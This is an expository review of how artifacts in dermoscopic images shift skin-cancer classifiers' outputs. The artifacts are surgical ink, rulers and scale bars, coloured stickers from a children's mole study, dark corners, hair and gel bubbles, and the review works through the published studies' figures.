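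On photographs of real lesions, "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) were among the concepts that raised the probability of "malignant". The researchers saw blue and purple ink in the photographs that matched these concepts most strongly. At least one of the two concepts was significant for darker skin whether or not the prompt included example photographs, but for lighter skin they were significant only without examples.

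To test a prediction based on this, the researchers used Google's Gemini 3 to generate close-ups of skin without any lesion, some light (types I–II on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from the palest skin to the darkest) and some dark (types V–VI). On each picture they drew four dots, each 30 pixels in radius, at random positions, using the same purple for both groups. They also made ten slightly rotated, shifted or cropped versions of each picture.

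They asked the model about every picture with and without dots, using prompts with no example photographs and prompts with 16. The 16 examples showed 4 malignant and 12 benign lesions, balanced between light and dark skin. They measured the change as the mean log-probability of "malignant" with dots minus the mean without them.

The results matched the prediction. The dots raised the probability of "malignant" on dark skin whether or not the prompt included examples, but on light skin only when it had none. The model's weights stayed the same, so its reliance on ink depended on what else the user had put in the prompt. The researchers suggest that the example photographs may have contained different amounts of ink for different skin types. If so, a hospital could change a model's response to ink by choosing different examples.

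Contrast between ink and skin doesn't easily explain the difference, because the effect persisted on dark skin, where dark purple dots should be harder to see.

The experiment is further from clinical use than the Heidelberg one. The pictures contained no lesions, so it shows that dots can influence the model's answer about blank skin, but does not show whether they would outweigh the appearance of an actual mole. The outcome was the probability of the word "malignant", which can rise without exceeding that of "benign". The ten versions of each picture are not independent, so the standard errors probably understate the true uncertainty.

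The same researchers found that the background can affect the answer even without ink. In a larger model, OpenFlamingo-4B, concept ranking linked words related to faces, necks and scalps to a lower probability of "malignant". Generated pictures confirmed this for faces and scalps, where the probability was significantly lower than on plain skin. If the same happens with real lesions, the model could miss melanomas on the head.

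## Rulers and scale bars

Many accounts of AI in medicine repeat the story that an early skin cancer network had learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. The story comes from something the network's developers said, but they never published a measurement of the effect. The Heidelberg group later ran a controlled test on the commercial device they had already tested with ink.

### Where the ruler story comes from

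Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, trained a network at Stanford University on 129,450 images, of which only 3,374 were dermoscopic. It matched at least 21 dermatologists on biopsied lesions, with an AUC above 0.91 in each of three tests. The paper doesn't mention rulers. The researchers concluded from heat maps of nine example photographs that the network focused on the lesions and ignored the background.

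Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist and co-author of the paper, later told The Daily Beast in a 2017 interview that dermatologists tended to measure only the lesions that worried them. Images with a ruler therefore showed malignant lesions more often, and the algorithm was more likely to classify them as malignant. He repeated this in *The artificial brain as doctor* (Dermatology Times, 2018).

The remark appeared in a scientific journal in October 2018, when Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) replied to two letters about automated diagnosis in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*. Three of the five authors, including Novoa, had worked on the 2017 paper. Narla and colleagues gave rulers as an example of the problems that unstandardised photographs can cause, and wrote that their algorithm "appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant".

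None of these three accounts gives figures for how many images contained a ruler, how often the network flagged those images, or how it scored the same lesion with and without one. The group may have checked this privately, but the published remark would also be true of a network that ignored rulers completely. Suppose 60% of the images with a ruler and 20% of the rest are malignant, and a classifier that ignores rulers has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It will flag 58% of the images with a ruler and 26% of the others, because more of the images with a ruler are malignant.

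Retellings made the claim stronger. The blogger Alex (2023), in *AI and the ruler*, quotes a version in which heat maps revealed that a ruler was "the single most influential thing this model was looking for", and traces the story back to the 2018 reply, which contains no such claim. The group had drawn the opposite conclusion from the nine heat maps it published, although those maps can't rule out that the network relied on rulers. A map shows how a network treats a ruler only if the photograph contains one. Other retellings attach the story directly to the 2017 paper. Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research, lists a post saying that the model in a "famous dermatology paper" turned out to be using rulers.

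The Stanford remark is therefore good evidence that the group saw an association in its data, but weaker evidence that the network relied on it. If the network relied on rulers, they may have improved its test results, because the test photographs, though new to the network, came from sources that had also supplied training images (Stanford's hospital, an Edinburgh image library and the ISIC archive).

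### Six scale bars on the same 130 lesions

Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, measured the effect of scale bars, which the Stanford group had only remarked on. They again used Moleanalyzer-Pro, whose training set had by then grown to more than 150,000 images. They took dermoscopic images of 107 nevi and 23 melanomas and digitally added scale bars, the small rulers that show millimetres, in six designs from different manufacturers. With the unaltered originals, this gave seven versions of each lesion, or 910 images.

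Four of the six bars significantly reduced the device's specificity (p < 0.001 for each). The table converts the percentages to numbers of lesions for the original images and for the least and most harmful of those four bars.

| | No bar | Least harmful of the four | Most harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 87.9% | 43.9% | 0% |
| Nevi called benign | 94 | 47 | 0 |
| Nevi called malignant | 13 | 60 | 107 |
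| Melanomas called malignant | 20 of 23 | 20 to 22 of 23 | 20 to 22 of 23 |

Without a scale bar, the device flagged 33 lesions, of which 20 were melanomas. With the most harmful bar, it flagged nearly every lesion, and only about one in six of those was a melanoma, so a doctor would learn almost nothing from a flag. Ink markings caused fewer false positives in the earlier study, where 58 of the 107 nevi were falsely flagged.

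Sensitivity stayed between 87% and 95.7% with every scale bar, and none of the changes was significant. This is weak evidence that the bars don't affect melanoma scores, because the device had missed only three melanomas to begin with. The result does suggest that the practical harm is false alarms.

The device detected at most 22 of the 23 melanomas with any scale bar. With the most harmful bar, it called all 107 nevi malignant but still called at least one melanoma benign, so that melanoma must have scored lower than every nevus. A bar that added the same amount to every lesion's score could not cause this unless that melanoma already had the lowest score without the bar.

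The AUC, which measures ranking across all thresholds, was 0.953 without a scale bar. Two of the bars lowered it significantly, to 0.848 and 0.520. Of the 2,461 possible pairs of a melanoma and a nevus, the device put about 116 in the wrong order on the original images, about 374 with the first of these bars and about 1,180 with the second. An AUC of 0.520 is close to guessing, and changing the threshold would not fix the ranking.

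Four bars greatly reduced specificity, but only two bars lowered the AUC significantly, so at least two of the four left the ranking of lesions largely intact. With those bars, the device mostly scored all lesions too high, and a clinic could recover much of the lost specificity by raising the threshold for images with that bar. The study included only 23 melanomas, though, so it could have missed a moderate fall in AUC.

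### Why one bar matters and another doesn't

Two of the six scale bars caused no significant loss of specificity. If the device had learned to associate rulers in general with melanoma, all six should have raised its scores. It seems instead to have responded to the appearance of particular bars.

Scale bars from different manufacturers can differ in colour, thickness, length, position and tick pattern, so they can activate quite different filters in the network. Shrinking the photograph adds to these differences. When a photograph 1,500 pixels wide is reduced to 299 pixels, a thick bar remains visible, but a tick two pixels wide shrinks to less than half a pixel, and a row of such ticks fades into a faint grey band.

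The training images may also matter, if some scale bars appeared mainly beside melanomas and others did not. As with ink, nobody outside the company can check this.

The study compared complete bars, so it doesn't show which property caused the harm. Someone could find out by redrawing the most harmful bar several times and changing one property each time, such as making it white instead of black or moving it to the opposite edge.

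Testing a classifier with only one scale bar is not enough. A tester who picked one of these six bars at random would have had a one in three chance of seeing no significant loss of specificity, and might have declared the device safe. With two bars picked at random, the chance that neither would show a significant loss falls to one in fifteen.

### Rulers on the skin and scales drawn by software

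Novoa was talking about the ordinary rulers that doctors lay beside lesions, while the Heidelberg study concerned the scales that come with imaging equipment. Both appear in photographs as lines with ticks.

A physical ruler lies at a different angle each time, reflects light and may cover some skin. Software draws its scale in the same place and style on every photograph, whatever the lesion looks like. A physical ruler can therefore be a sign that a doctor was worried about the lesion, while a software scale identifies the source of the picture.

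A classifier that relies on physical rulers makes mistakes on the lesions that someone chose to measure, while one that relies on a particular software scale bar might work well for years and then, when the clinic installs new equipment, start flagging nearly every mole.

Software scales are easier to deal with in principle, because the program could save the picture without the scale and store the magnification separately, whereas a physical ruler is part of the photograph. Winkler and colleagues recommended keeping scale bars out of images meant for a classifier unless a specific measure counteracts their effect. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object in *Skin Deep Unlearning* that it is unrealistic to expect every dermatologist to give up rulers and markings, and that doing without them might make the doctors less accurate.

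According to *Skin Deep Unlearning*, the Heidelberg group also compared digitally superimposed rulers with real ones on the skin and found no statistically significant difference. This supports using digital rulers as stand-ins, at least for this device, though it doesn't prove that the two have the same effect.

A ruler also shows the size of the lesion, which a classifier could properly use. *GraphDerm* (2025) describes a classifier that takes physical scale as an input. It trains models to find rulers and estimate the scale, using synthetic dermoscopic images with rulers and millimetre markers of several designs drawn in. One tool measures how often two ruler pixels lie a given distance apart. Evenly spaced ticks produce peaks in this measure, and the spacing of these peaks gives the number of pixels per millimetre. If the peaks come every 20 pixels and the ticks are 1 mm apart, a lesion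 160 pixels wide measures 8 mm.

A classifier that used rulers to measure lesions would raise its score for large lesions and lower it for small ones. Moleanalyzer-Pro classified all 107 nevi as malignant when one scale bar was present, so it was not using the bar to measure them, unless the bar's scale was so wrong that every mole looked enormous.

### Rulers and other classifiers

Tests on other networks have given mixed results. The largest effect comes from *Skin Deep Unlearning*, for which Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei deliberately skewed the training data to produce one, removing the benign images with rulers and adding 18 altered copies of each malignant one. They tested the network on the unmarked photographs from the ink study, with and without superimposed rulers, because the images from the 2021 Heidelberg study were not available to other researchers. Averaged over six training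 runs, its AUC was 0.999 on the plain photographs and 0.831 on the same lesions with rulers.

This shows that a strong enough association in the training images can make a classifier rely on rulers. It is weak evidence of how much reliance to expect from ordinary data, because the researchers chose the amount of skew to match the damage seen in Heidelberg.

Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, studied a network that they had not deliberately skewed. They sorted lesion images and their heat maps into four groups by similarity. One group contained mostly pale lesions, very often with a ruler, so they suspected that the network was using rulers. To test this, they inserted black ruler marks of varying size, angle and position into images of 884 lesions.

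Inserting rulers changed the scores by an average of only 2.2 percentage points for malignant lesions and 1.2 for benign ones. As a control, the researchers also inserted red circles, which don't occur in the image collections they used, and these changed the scores by 2.3 and 1.5 points. On average, then, rulers affected this network's scores no more than red circles did. Black frames changed the scores by more than 30 points.

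Some effects were larger than the averages suggest. The biggest change from a ruler was 22 points, enough to change the classification of a lesion that scored between about 0.28 and 0.72 without it. In a few cases the ruler changed the classification from malignant to benign, which is the more dangerous error and the opposite of what the Stanford story would predict. The six Heidelberg bars had only black marks, so we can't assume the network would ignore every other design.

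*Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) reports a test with several ruler designs and three network architectures. The rulers lowered accuracy, though less than frames did.

Most recently, *CAMEO* tried to use heat maps to locate the lesion in HAM10000 images, but the maps consistently highlighted the ruler in the upper-right corner. The paper attributes this to the heat-map method, which responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges, and excludes that corner from its lesion masks. If this explanation is right, a ruler can light up on such a map even if it has little influence on the score, so the map can't replace an insertion test.

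## Coloured patches and dressings

The ink and scale bars in the Heidelberg tests raised malignancy scores. Coloured patches can lower them, because in public ISIC images the patches appear almost only beside benign lesions. A classifier that learns this association may classify a cancer as benign when there is a patch beside it.

### A study of schoolchildren's moles

For *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) downloaded 21,804 images from the ISIC archive. Patches appeared in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. The correlation between patches and malignancy works out at −0.30, slightly stronger than the 0.27 for frames. A program that scored images with a patch 0 and all others 1 would have an AUC of 0.73 without using any information from the lesion.

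The patches come from the Study of Nevi in Children (SONIC). Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, describe SONIC as the ISIC Archive's collection of benign lesions photographed with coloured patches. According to Scope, in *Principles for Melanoma Diagnosis Learned From the Study of Nevi in Children*, the researchers recruited children aged 11 to 14 from all the schools in the Framingham district of Massachusetts and followed some of their moles until the children were 17. The archive has a collection of 9,251 images of children's moles, dated February 2015. If all the patches that Nauta and colleagues counted come from this collection, about 97% of its images show a patch.

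Melanoma is rare in children, so the stickers could end up on harmless moles without anyone selecting them. Doctors judged these moles benign by examining them or by seeing no change in repeated photographs. The stickers became associated with benign moles when the archive pooled one project's photographs with those of hospitals that treat cancer.

The purpose of the stickers is less clear. Nauta and colleagues call them colour calibration charts, while Scope's account of the study doesn't mention them. Calibration requires known reference colours that stay the same from one photograph to the next, but some SONIC patches are orange and others green. They may have been labels that helped the researchers tell a child's moles apart or find the same mole at the next visit, but this is a guess.

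### Stickers, calibration charts and plasters

Papers on shortcuts use "patch", "colour chart" and "band-aid" almost interchangeably, although these are different objects and the evidence about them differs.

A true calibration chart shows several known colours, which software can compare with the recorded colours to correct the photograph. The simulator by Sizikova and colleagues can draw such charts. Nauta and colleagues used the plain stickers in their experiments, though they called them calibration charts, so their results don't show how a classifier would respond to a real chart.

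Plasters and other dressings are much rarer, with only 184 images in ISIC 2019 (0.7%) labelled as having a band-aid. All of them show nevi, which is odd because plasters often cover biopsy wounds and should sometimes appear near a melanoma. Some of these "band-aids" may be SONIC stickers. Looking up which collection the 184 images came from would be a way to check.

Rane and colleagues open their paper by saying that skin cancer models can rely on band-aids. To test their method, they inserted a microscope lens and a timestamp as artifacts, so their experiment doesn't measure how much a dressing changes a score, and the existing measurements are for stickers.

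### A patch beside a malignant lesion

Nauta and colleagues tested a classifier trained on the uncorrected images. They used VGG16, a standard convolutional network already trained to recognise everyday objects, and trained only its final layers on 80% of the ISIC images, keeping the other 20% for testing. They set the threshold at 0.40, lower than usual, to catch more cancers.

They then cut patches out of benign photographs and pasted them into malignant ones from the test set. They discarded the images in which the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of 492. The classifier flagged about 320 of these as malignant without a patch and only 69 with one, so its sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 19.1%.

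The patch changed the classifier's prediction to benign for about 78% of the malignant lesions it had initially classified correctly. The paper gives this figure as 69.5%, but that is the share of all 361 images.

A pasted patch also covers skin that the classifier might have needed. To check whether this caused the drop in scores, the researchers filled the same areas with artificial skin using inpainting, in which a second network generates pixels that fit the surroundings. The scores stayed close to the originals, so the patch itself had caused the drop.

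The researchers also ran the test in reverse, painting the patches out of benign images. Specificity on these images fell from 99.9% to 78.8%, a much smaller change than in the malignant images. The patch and the lesion both indicate a benign diagnosis in a benign image, so the classifier can usually still get the answer right from the lesion once the patch is gone. When a patch was added to a malignant image, the two conflicted, and the classifier usually followed the patch.

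Reimers (2021), in *Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features*, reached a similar conclusion without editing any images, by testing whether a classifier's output still varies with a feature once the diagnosis is taken into account. The ISIC classifiers in the study used colourful patches, as well as the patient's age and skin colour. This evidence is weaker than that from an insertion test because the patients with patches are children, whose moles may look more harmless. A classifier that ignored the patches could therefore still give these images lower scores.

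False reassurance is usually more dangerous than a false alarm. After a false alarm caused by ink or a ruler, a doctor looks at the lesion again and may remove a harmless mole. But if a patch lowers the classifier's score for a melanoma, there may be no second look, and the tumour can grow until it spreads. The mistake is also harder to discover, because doctors rarely biopsy a lesion they believe to be benign.

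### Why the test score hid the problem

Nauta and colleagues split their images into training and test sets at random. No malignant image in the collection had a patch, so the error that the patch causes could not occur in the test set, however large it was.

The shortcut also inflated the classifier's test results. The classifier's specificity was 75.0% overall, but 99.9% on the benign images with patches and 53.7% on those without, so it flagged nearly half of the benign lesions outside SONIC. If the patches had been painted out of the test images, the overall specificity would have been about 65%.

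Even 65% makes the classifier look better than it is, because the SONIC moles were easier to classify than the others. With their patches painted out, it still called 78.8% of them benign, compared with 53.7% of the remaining benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches tend to occur in images that are more clearly benign. The children's age may be the reason. In Scope's account, 34% of the moles on their backs at age 11 had a globular pattern and only 11% had a pigment network, whereas on the trunks of adults in their thirties the network is about three times as common as the globular pattern.

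A classifier could learn from these images that a globular pattern means a lesion is benign. The pattern is evidence from the lesion itself, but relying on it could still mislead. Scope warns that a new globular lesion in an elderly patient is uncommon and can be a recently described type of melanoma.

### Painting the patches out of the training images

Nauta and colleagues used the same inpainting method to correct the classifier, removing every patch from the training images and training it again. Rieger and colleagues had earlier tried to correct for the same patches by penalising the network during training for using them.

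The available masks sometimes left a rim of the patch uncovered, and the inpainting network could have used the rim's colour to restore the patch. The researchers therefore enlarged every mask slightly. They also trained the network only on images without patches, so that it learned to generate skin.

| Test images | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All malignant: sensitivity | 90.2% | 86.8% |
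| All benign: specificity | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| 361 malignant, no patch: sensitivity | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Same 361, patch inserted: sensitivity | 19.1% | 51.2% |
| Benign with patch: specificity | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Same images, patch painted out: specificity | 78.8% | 99.3% |

Ordinary accuracy barely changed. Sensitivity fell by 3.4 points and specificity rose by 2.5, about what a small change in threshold might produce. A developer who cared most about catching cancers and looked only at the first two rows would choose the original classifier, even though it misses four in five malignant lesions that have a patch beside them.

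The repair ended the dependence on patches in benign images, but only reduced it in malignant ones. Inserting a patch still changed the classification of 33.5% of the 361 malignant images, down from 69.5%. Sensitivity fell from 83.9% to 51.2%, so the classifier detected about 39% fewer malignant lesions.

The retrained classifier had not been trained on any ISIC images with patches, so nothing in the training images determined how it should respond to a bright disc of colour. Nauta and colleagues suggest that its predictions were unreliable for this reason. Their method also kept the network's earlier layers fixed. Those layers could already detect strong colours and sharp outlines, and retraining changed only how the final layers used that information. Training on images with patches beside both malignant and benign lesions would encourage the classifier to disregard them.

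Inpainting may also have introduced a new cue. All the artificial skin in the new training set was beside benign lesions, so the classifier could have learned to associate the two. Nauta and colleagues considered this and found little evidence for it, since painting out the patches hardly changed the retrained classifier's predictions for benign images. However, it already classified 99.9% of those images as benign, so the test could hardly have detected a shift toward benign.

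In another, more worrying check, they painted artificial skin over random areas of images that had never contained a patch. The original classifier's sensitivity fell by 3.2 points and its specificity rose by 2.2, while the retrained classifier's sensitivity fell by 7.5 points and its specificity rose by 4.6. Some of the painted areas covered part of a lesion, which could affect either classifier. But the larger shift towards "benign" after retraining is what displacement would produce, with artificial skin partly taking over the role of the patch.

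### A program that named the patches

Nauta and colleagues knew about the coloured patches before they began their study. Xiang and colleagues tried to find such cues automatically with S²COPE, which trains a program to describe images in short phrases.

A model that handles both images and text writes 16 descriptions of each training image. A second model, CLIP, scores how much better each description fits its own image than the other images in the batch. The first model is then trained to favour the higher-scoring descriptions, and the cycle repeats ten times. "Brown spot on skin" would score poorly in a batch of skin photographs because it fits most of them. The researchers trained the first model on photographs of plants and animals, then applied it to 29,967 ISIC images without further training. Its descriptions included "orange circular marker", "green circular patch" and "round sticker-like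 texture", although the researchers had given it no information about patches.

The next step, choosing which phrases to act on, did require knowing about the SONIC patches. The researchers ranked groups of phrases by how well they separated SONIC images from the rest and kept the top ten. Someone who didn't know about the patches would have had to notice the sticker phrases in a long list and suspect that they mattered.

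The researchers used the ten groups to filter the training set, which removed 6,463 images. Of the removed images, 95.5% came from SONIC (precision), and the filter removed 83.4% of the training set's SONIC images (recall). These figures imply that the training set had about 7,400 SONIC images, of which about 1,230 remained after filtering. They also support the link to the ISIC Archive's collection of children's moles, because 7,400 is about four-fifths of that collection's 9,251 images, a usual share for training.

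The classifier in this experiment scores how closely an image matches each phrase and adds up the weighted scores. Xiang and colleagues trained the weights before and after filtering, then inserted patches into malignant test images that the classifier had classified correctly. Before filtering, it misclassified 74.9% of these images once the patch was added, close to the 78% in the comparable calculation for Nauta and colleagues. After filtering, it still misclassified 59.9%.

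One reason for the large remainder is that the 1,230 SONIC images left in the training set all showed benign lesions. The patch was rarer but still a perfect sign of a benign lesion, so the classifier could still gain by using it.

The researchers also kept the same list of phrases and retrained only the weights. As long as the list contains "green circular patch", the classifier can detect a patch directly. Deleting such phrases might not stop patches from affecting the result, because CLIP condenses the whole photograph into one set of numbers before comparing it with any phrase. A patch changes those numbers, and therefore how well the photograph matches phrases about the lesion.

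Even a perfect filter would probably have left errors. Nauta and colleagues painted out every patch they had a mask for, and their retrained classifier still misclassified about 39% of the malignant lesions it had caught. Neither filtering nor painting out patches gave the classifier examples of malignant lesions with a patch beside them.

Filtering out images with stickers also discards the lesions in them. This removed most of the children's moles from the training set, and a classifier trained on the remaining images may be worse at recognising harmless moles in young patients. Xiang and colleagues do not report how the filter affected accuracy on ordinary images.

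## Dark corners, hair and gel bubbles

Ink, rulers and patches usually sit beside the lesion, so a classifier could in principle ignore them. Hair and gel bubbles often lie on top of it, and dark corners can cut off its edge. Hair, bubbles and dark corners can therefore cause errors even in a classifier that has not learned to associate them with a diagnosis.

### Hiding the lesion or predicting the diagnosis

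Obstruction is the loss of information when an artifact covers part of the lesion. It would reduce a classifier's accuracy even if the artifact were equally common in training images of melanomas and nevi. An artifact can act as a shortcut without touching the lesion, because the classifier uses its presence as evidence for a diagnosis.

Obstruction tends to blur the differences between lesions, so the ranking gets worse and the AUC falls. In *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021) blurred dermoscopic images, which is close to a pure loss of information. The heaviest blur lowered one network's AUC from 0.92 to 0.62. A shortcut artifact that appears on every image can instead push all the scores in one direction and leave the AUC almost unchanged, as in the invented example with ink on all ten images.

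Inserting an artifact only on the skin around the lesion can separate the two more directly, because an artifact there can't change the score by covering the lesion.

### Why a dark ring can identify a camera set-up

A photograph has dark corners if its rectangular frame takes in more than the dermatoscope's round lens shows. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lenses used for the ISIC images range from 10 to 30 mm in diameter. If a square frame covers an area 20 mm by 20 mm, its diagonal is 28 mm, so a 30 mm lens would fill the whole frame, while a 10 mm lens would leave 80% of it black.

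The ring's diameter, its position and the softness of its edge therefore depend on the dermatoscope, the camera and the zoom. A clinic that never changes these will produce the same ring in every photograph, and a network could use the ring to recognise the clinic. The ring identifies a clinic imperfectly, because one device gives different rings at different zoom settings and photographers often crop the ring out.

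Dark corners can also be a sign of a large lesion. Pewton and colleagues point out that a dermatologist may be unable to zoom in far enough to remove them while keeping a large lesion in the picture. Since melanomas are usually larger than nevi, lesion size may explain some of the association between dark corners and melanoma.

That association is strong in public images. In *Dark Corner on Skin Lesion Image Dataset*, Pewton and Yap (2022) labelled artifacts in 9,810 ISIC images, half of which showed melanomas.

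| | Melanomas (4,905) | Other lesions (4,905) | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 2,062 | 569 | 0.34 |
| Black bars along the edge | 66 | 270 | −0.11 |
| Air bubbles | 1,571 | 779 | 0.19 |
| Hair | 2,784 | 3,212 | −0.09 |

Of the images with dark corners, 78% show a melanoma. Black bars have the opposite association, so a single "frame" label that includes both, like the one Mikołajczyk and colleagues used in 2022, understates the association between dark corners and melanoma. The proportion of melanomas varied little with the size of the dark ring, from 75% to 84% across size classes, including rings that covered less than 1% of the picture.

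### Dark corners and the commercial classifier

The Heidelberg group, which had tested the device Moleanalyzer-Pro with ink and scale bars, also tested it with dark corners. In *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021) started with photographs of 233 lesions without dark corners, 60 malignant and 173 benign. They added small, medium and large dark corners to copies of each photograph, covering 7%, 25% and 50% of the picture, which gave 932 images including the originals. In a square image, the large version would leave a clear circle about 80% as wide as the picture.

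Small and medium corners made no notable difference. Large ones did:

| | No dark corners | Large dark corners |
|---|---|---|
| Benign lesions called benign (specificity) | 167 of 173 (96.5%) | 152 of 173 (87.9%) |
| Malignant lesions called malignant (sensitivity) | 54 of 60 (90.0%) | 58 of 60 (96.7%) |
| AUC | 0.961 | 0.962 |

False alarms rose from 6 to 21, and specificity fell significantly (p < 0.001). Sensitivity also rose, as one would expect if scores rose generally, but not significantly. Of the 10,380 possible pairs of a malignant and a benign lesion, the device ranked about 405 in the wrong order without dark corners and about 394 with large ones.

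Large dark corners seem to have shifted the classifier's scores upward, with much the same effect as lowering the threshold. It caught a few more cancers but also raised more false alarms. The corners probably didn't obstruct the lesions, since hiding important parts of them should have damaged the ranking, and the AUC held steady. A steady AUC doesn't prove that every lesion kept its rank, because swaps in opposite directions can cancel out.

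As with some of the scale bars, a higher threshold could recover the lost specificity, but the clinic would have to apply it only to photographs with large dark corners. If it used one threshold for all photographs, a benign lesion photographed with large dark corners could still score higher than a melanoma photographed without them.

Pewton and Yap criticise the study for using few images and only one network, and note that most of the patients were fair-skinned people in Germany with an increased risk of melanoma. The small number of images matters less for the finding, because every lesion served as its own control. The use of only one network is a more serious limitation, because other networks may respond differently.

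### How much the score varies between ordinary photographs

A score can also change when nobody adds anything to the picture. *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, a 2026 poster by Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues, reported how much the same product's scores vary across repeated photographs of a lesion. They took 2,744 images of 385 lesions, about seven per lesion, at two zoom levels and in different rotations, and repeated some with no changes.

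The score changed by 0.102 on average between images of the same lesion, and the predicted class changed in 7.5% of cases. The intraclass correlation was 0.872, so about 87% of the variation in scores came from differences between lesions and the rest from differences between photographs of the same lesion. Agreement was highest between plain repeat photographs.

The table compares this ordinary variation with the effects of the three artifacts. For the artifacts, the last column is a minimum because it is based on the change in the number of lesions called benign or malignant, so changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

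| Change to the photograph | Lesions | Specificity | AUC | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical ink | 130 | 84.1% → 45.8% | 0.969 → 0.922 | at least 32% |
| Scale bars, worst results | 130 | 87.9% → 0% | 0.953 → 0.520 | at least 72% |
| Large dark corners | 233 | 96.5% → 87.9% | 0.961 → 0.962 | at least 8% |
| Repeat, rotation or zoom | 385 | 87.8% at baseline | 0.947 at baseline | 7.5% |

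The rows are only roughly comparable. The two worst scale-bar results may come from different bars. The lesions also differed between studies, and those in the poster included 51 that did not arise from pigment cells. The software changed too. The version tested in *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* (Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) was trained on 129,487 images, fewer than the version in the scale-bar study.

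Even so, ink and the worst scale bars clearly had a much larger effect than taking another photograph. Ink raised the mean score of the nevi by 0.38, nearly four times the average change between repeat photographs. Large dark corners changed about as many verdicts as ordinary variation did, but mostly towards malignant. Rotating the camera presumably raises some scores and lowers others, so it would barely change a clinic's overall false-alarm rate. For a single patient near the threshold, dark corners and ordinary variation are equally troublesome.

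Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*, trained networks of three designs to tell melanomas from nevi and tested them on several images of each lesion. All three changed their answers between images of the same lesion, both when the images were separate photographs and when the researchers had rotated or zoomed them by computer. Three remedies, including training on extra altered images, reduced the problem. They helped less with the real photographs than with the computer-made changes, which is a reason to be careful with remedies tested only on edited images.

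### Dark corners on research classifiers

Adding black frames to images has had widely varying effects on research networks trained on public images. In a 2020 experiment by Mikołajczyk and colleagues, inserting a frame switched the prediction to malignant for 197 of 884 lesions (22%), although the frames usually covered no part of the lesion. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* reports that adding a frame switched almost all samples from benign to malignant. But when Mikołajczyk and colleagues inserted five different frames into 7,530 test images in 2022, an average of only 129 predictions (1.7%) changed, though the number varied greatly between frames. Large frames usually moved predictions towards malignant and thin ones towards benign.

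The strength of the association in the training images doesn't explain this range well. In a further experiment from 2022, the same researchers added 15,000 synthetic malignant images to the training set, made with one of two image generators. Frames appeared in 37% and 38% of the images they checked from the two generators, compared with 25% of real photographs of malignant lesions. If the classifier's reliance on frames simply followed the strength of the association, both additions should have increased it. But the average number of changed predictions rose from 129 to 223 with one generator and fell to 59 with the other.

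A classifier can rely on dark corners even if its training images had none. Pewton and colleagues trained a network on 5,512 images without dark corners and tested it on 4,124 images that all had them, split equally between melanomas and other lesions. On images with large dark corners, the network classified 99% of the melanomas and 99% of the other lesions as malignant.

Painting over the large corners raised specificity from 1% to 50%, which shows that the corners caused many of these errors. They did not cause all of them. The network's specificity was only 26% even on images where the dark area covered less than 1% of the picture, so the test images must have been difficult for other reasons too.

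The network relies on the dark corners without having learned a shortcut, because the training images contained no association to learn. The researchers suggest that the network mistakes the black area for the dark brown or black colour of some melanomas. The training images may also have left the network's response to a large black region undetermined, much as with the coloured patches after Nauta and colleagues had painted them out. Either way, leaving images with dark corners out of the training set does not teach a network to ignore dark corners.

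### Hair

Hair can hide a lesion's border and texture, as Sizikova and colleagues note. It is also weakly associated with benign lesions in the public images, so a classifier could learn to treat hair as a sign that a lesion is benign. Either effect would make the classifier miss melanomas, so the two are hard to tell apart.

The best numbers come from the 2022 study by Mikołajczyk and colleagues, who copied real hair from some photographs into others. Of the 7,530 test images, about 1,020 were of malignant lesions. Dense hair changed an average of 90 predictions from malignant to benign, or 8.8% of the malignant lesions, and 19 from benign to malignant. Medium hair changed 27 predictions in total. Short, shaved hair changed 67 from malignant to benign and 10 the other way, though a few of the five hair patterns caused most of these changes.

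Dense hair was about twice as common on benign lesions as on malignant ones in the labelled images, so the classifier could have learned to treat it as a benign sign. But short hair was about equally common on both (45 benign, 51 malignant) and still made the classifier miss melanomas. This suggests that short hair, at least, causes errors by obscuring the lesion rather than through a learned association.

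Obstruction can't fully explain how dense hair changes the classifier's predictions. When the researchers trained the classifier with synthetic malignant images from one of their generators, the same dense hair switched 344 benign lesions to malignant instead of 19. The hair covered as much of each lesion as before, so the difference must come from what the classifier had learned. A clearer test would add hair only to the skin around the lesion, then only to the lesion, and compare the results.

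### Gel bubbles, gel borders and reflections

In the images that Pewton and Yap labelled, air bubbles were twice as common beside melanomas as beside other lesions, so a classifier could learn to use bubbles as a sign of melanoma. This association is much stronger than the 0.055 that Bissoto and colleagues found in ISIC 2019. A bubble over the lesion can also distort or hide the pigment below it.

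There appears to be no published figure for how much bubbles alone change a classifier's scores. *The Role in Teledermoscopy of an Inexpensive and Easy-to-Use Smartphone Device* attributes some of its networks' difficulties with images from a contact dermatoscope to bubbles and poor focus, but does not measure their effect. Petrie and colleagues left bubbles out of their tests because the smartphone photographs they studied don't contain any, and they left out hair because it is difficult to simulate realistically.

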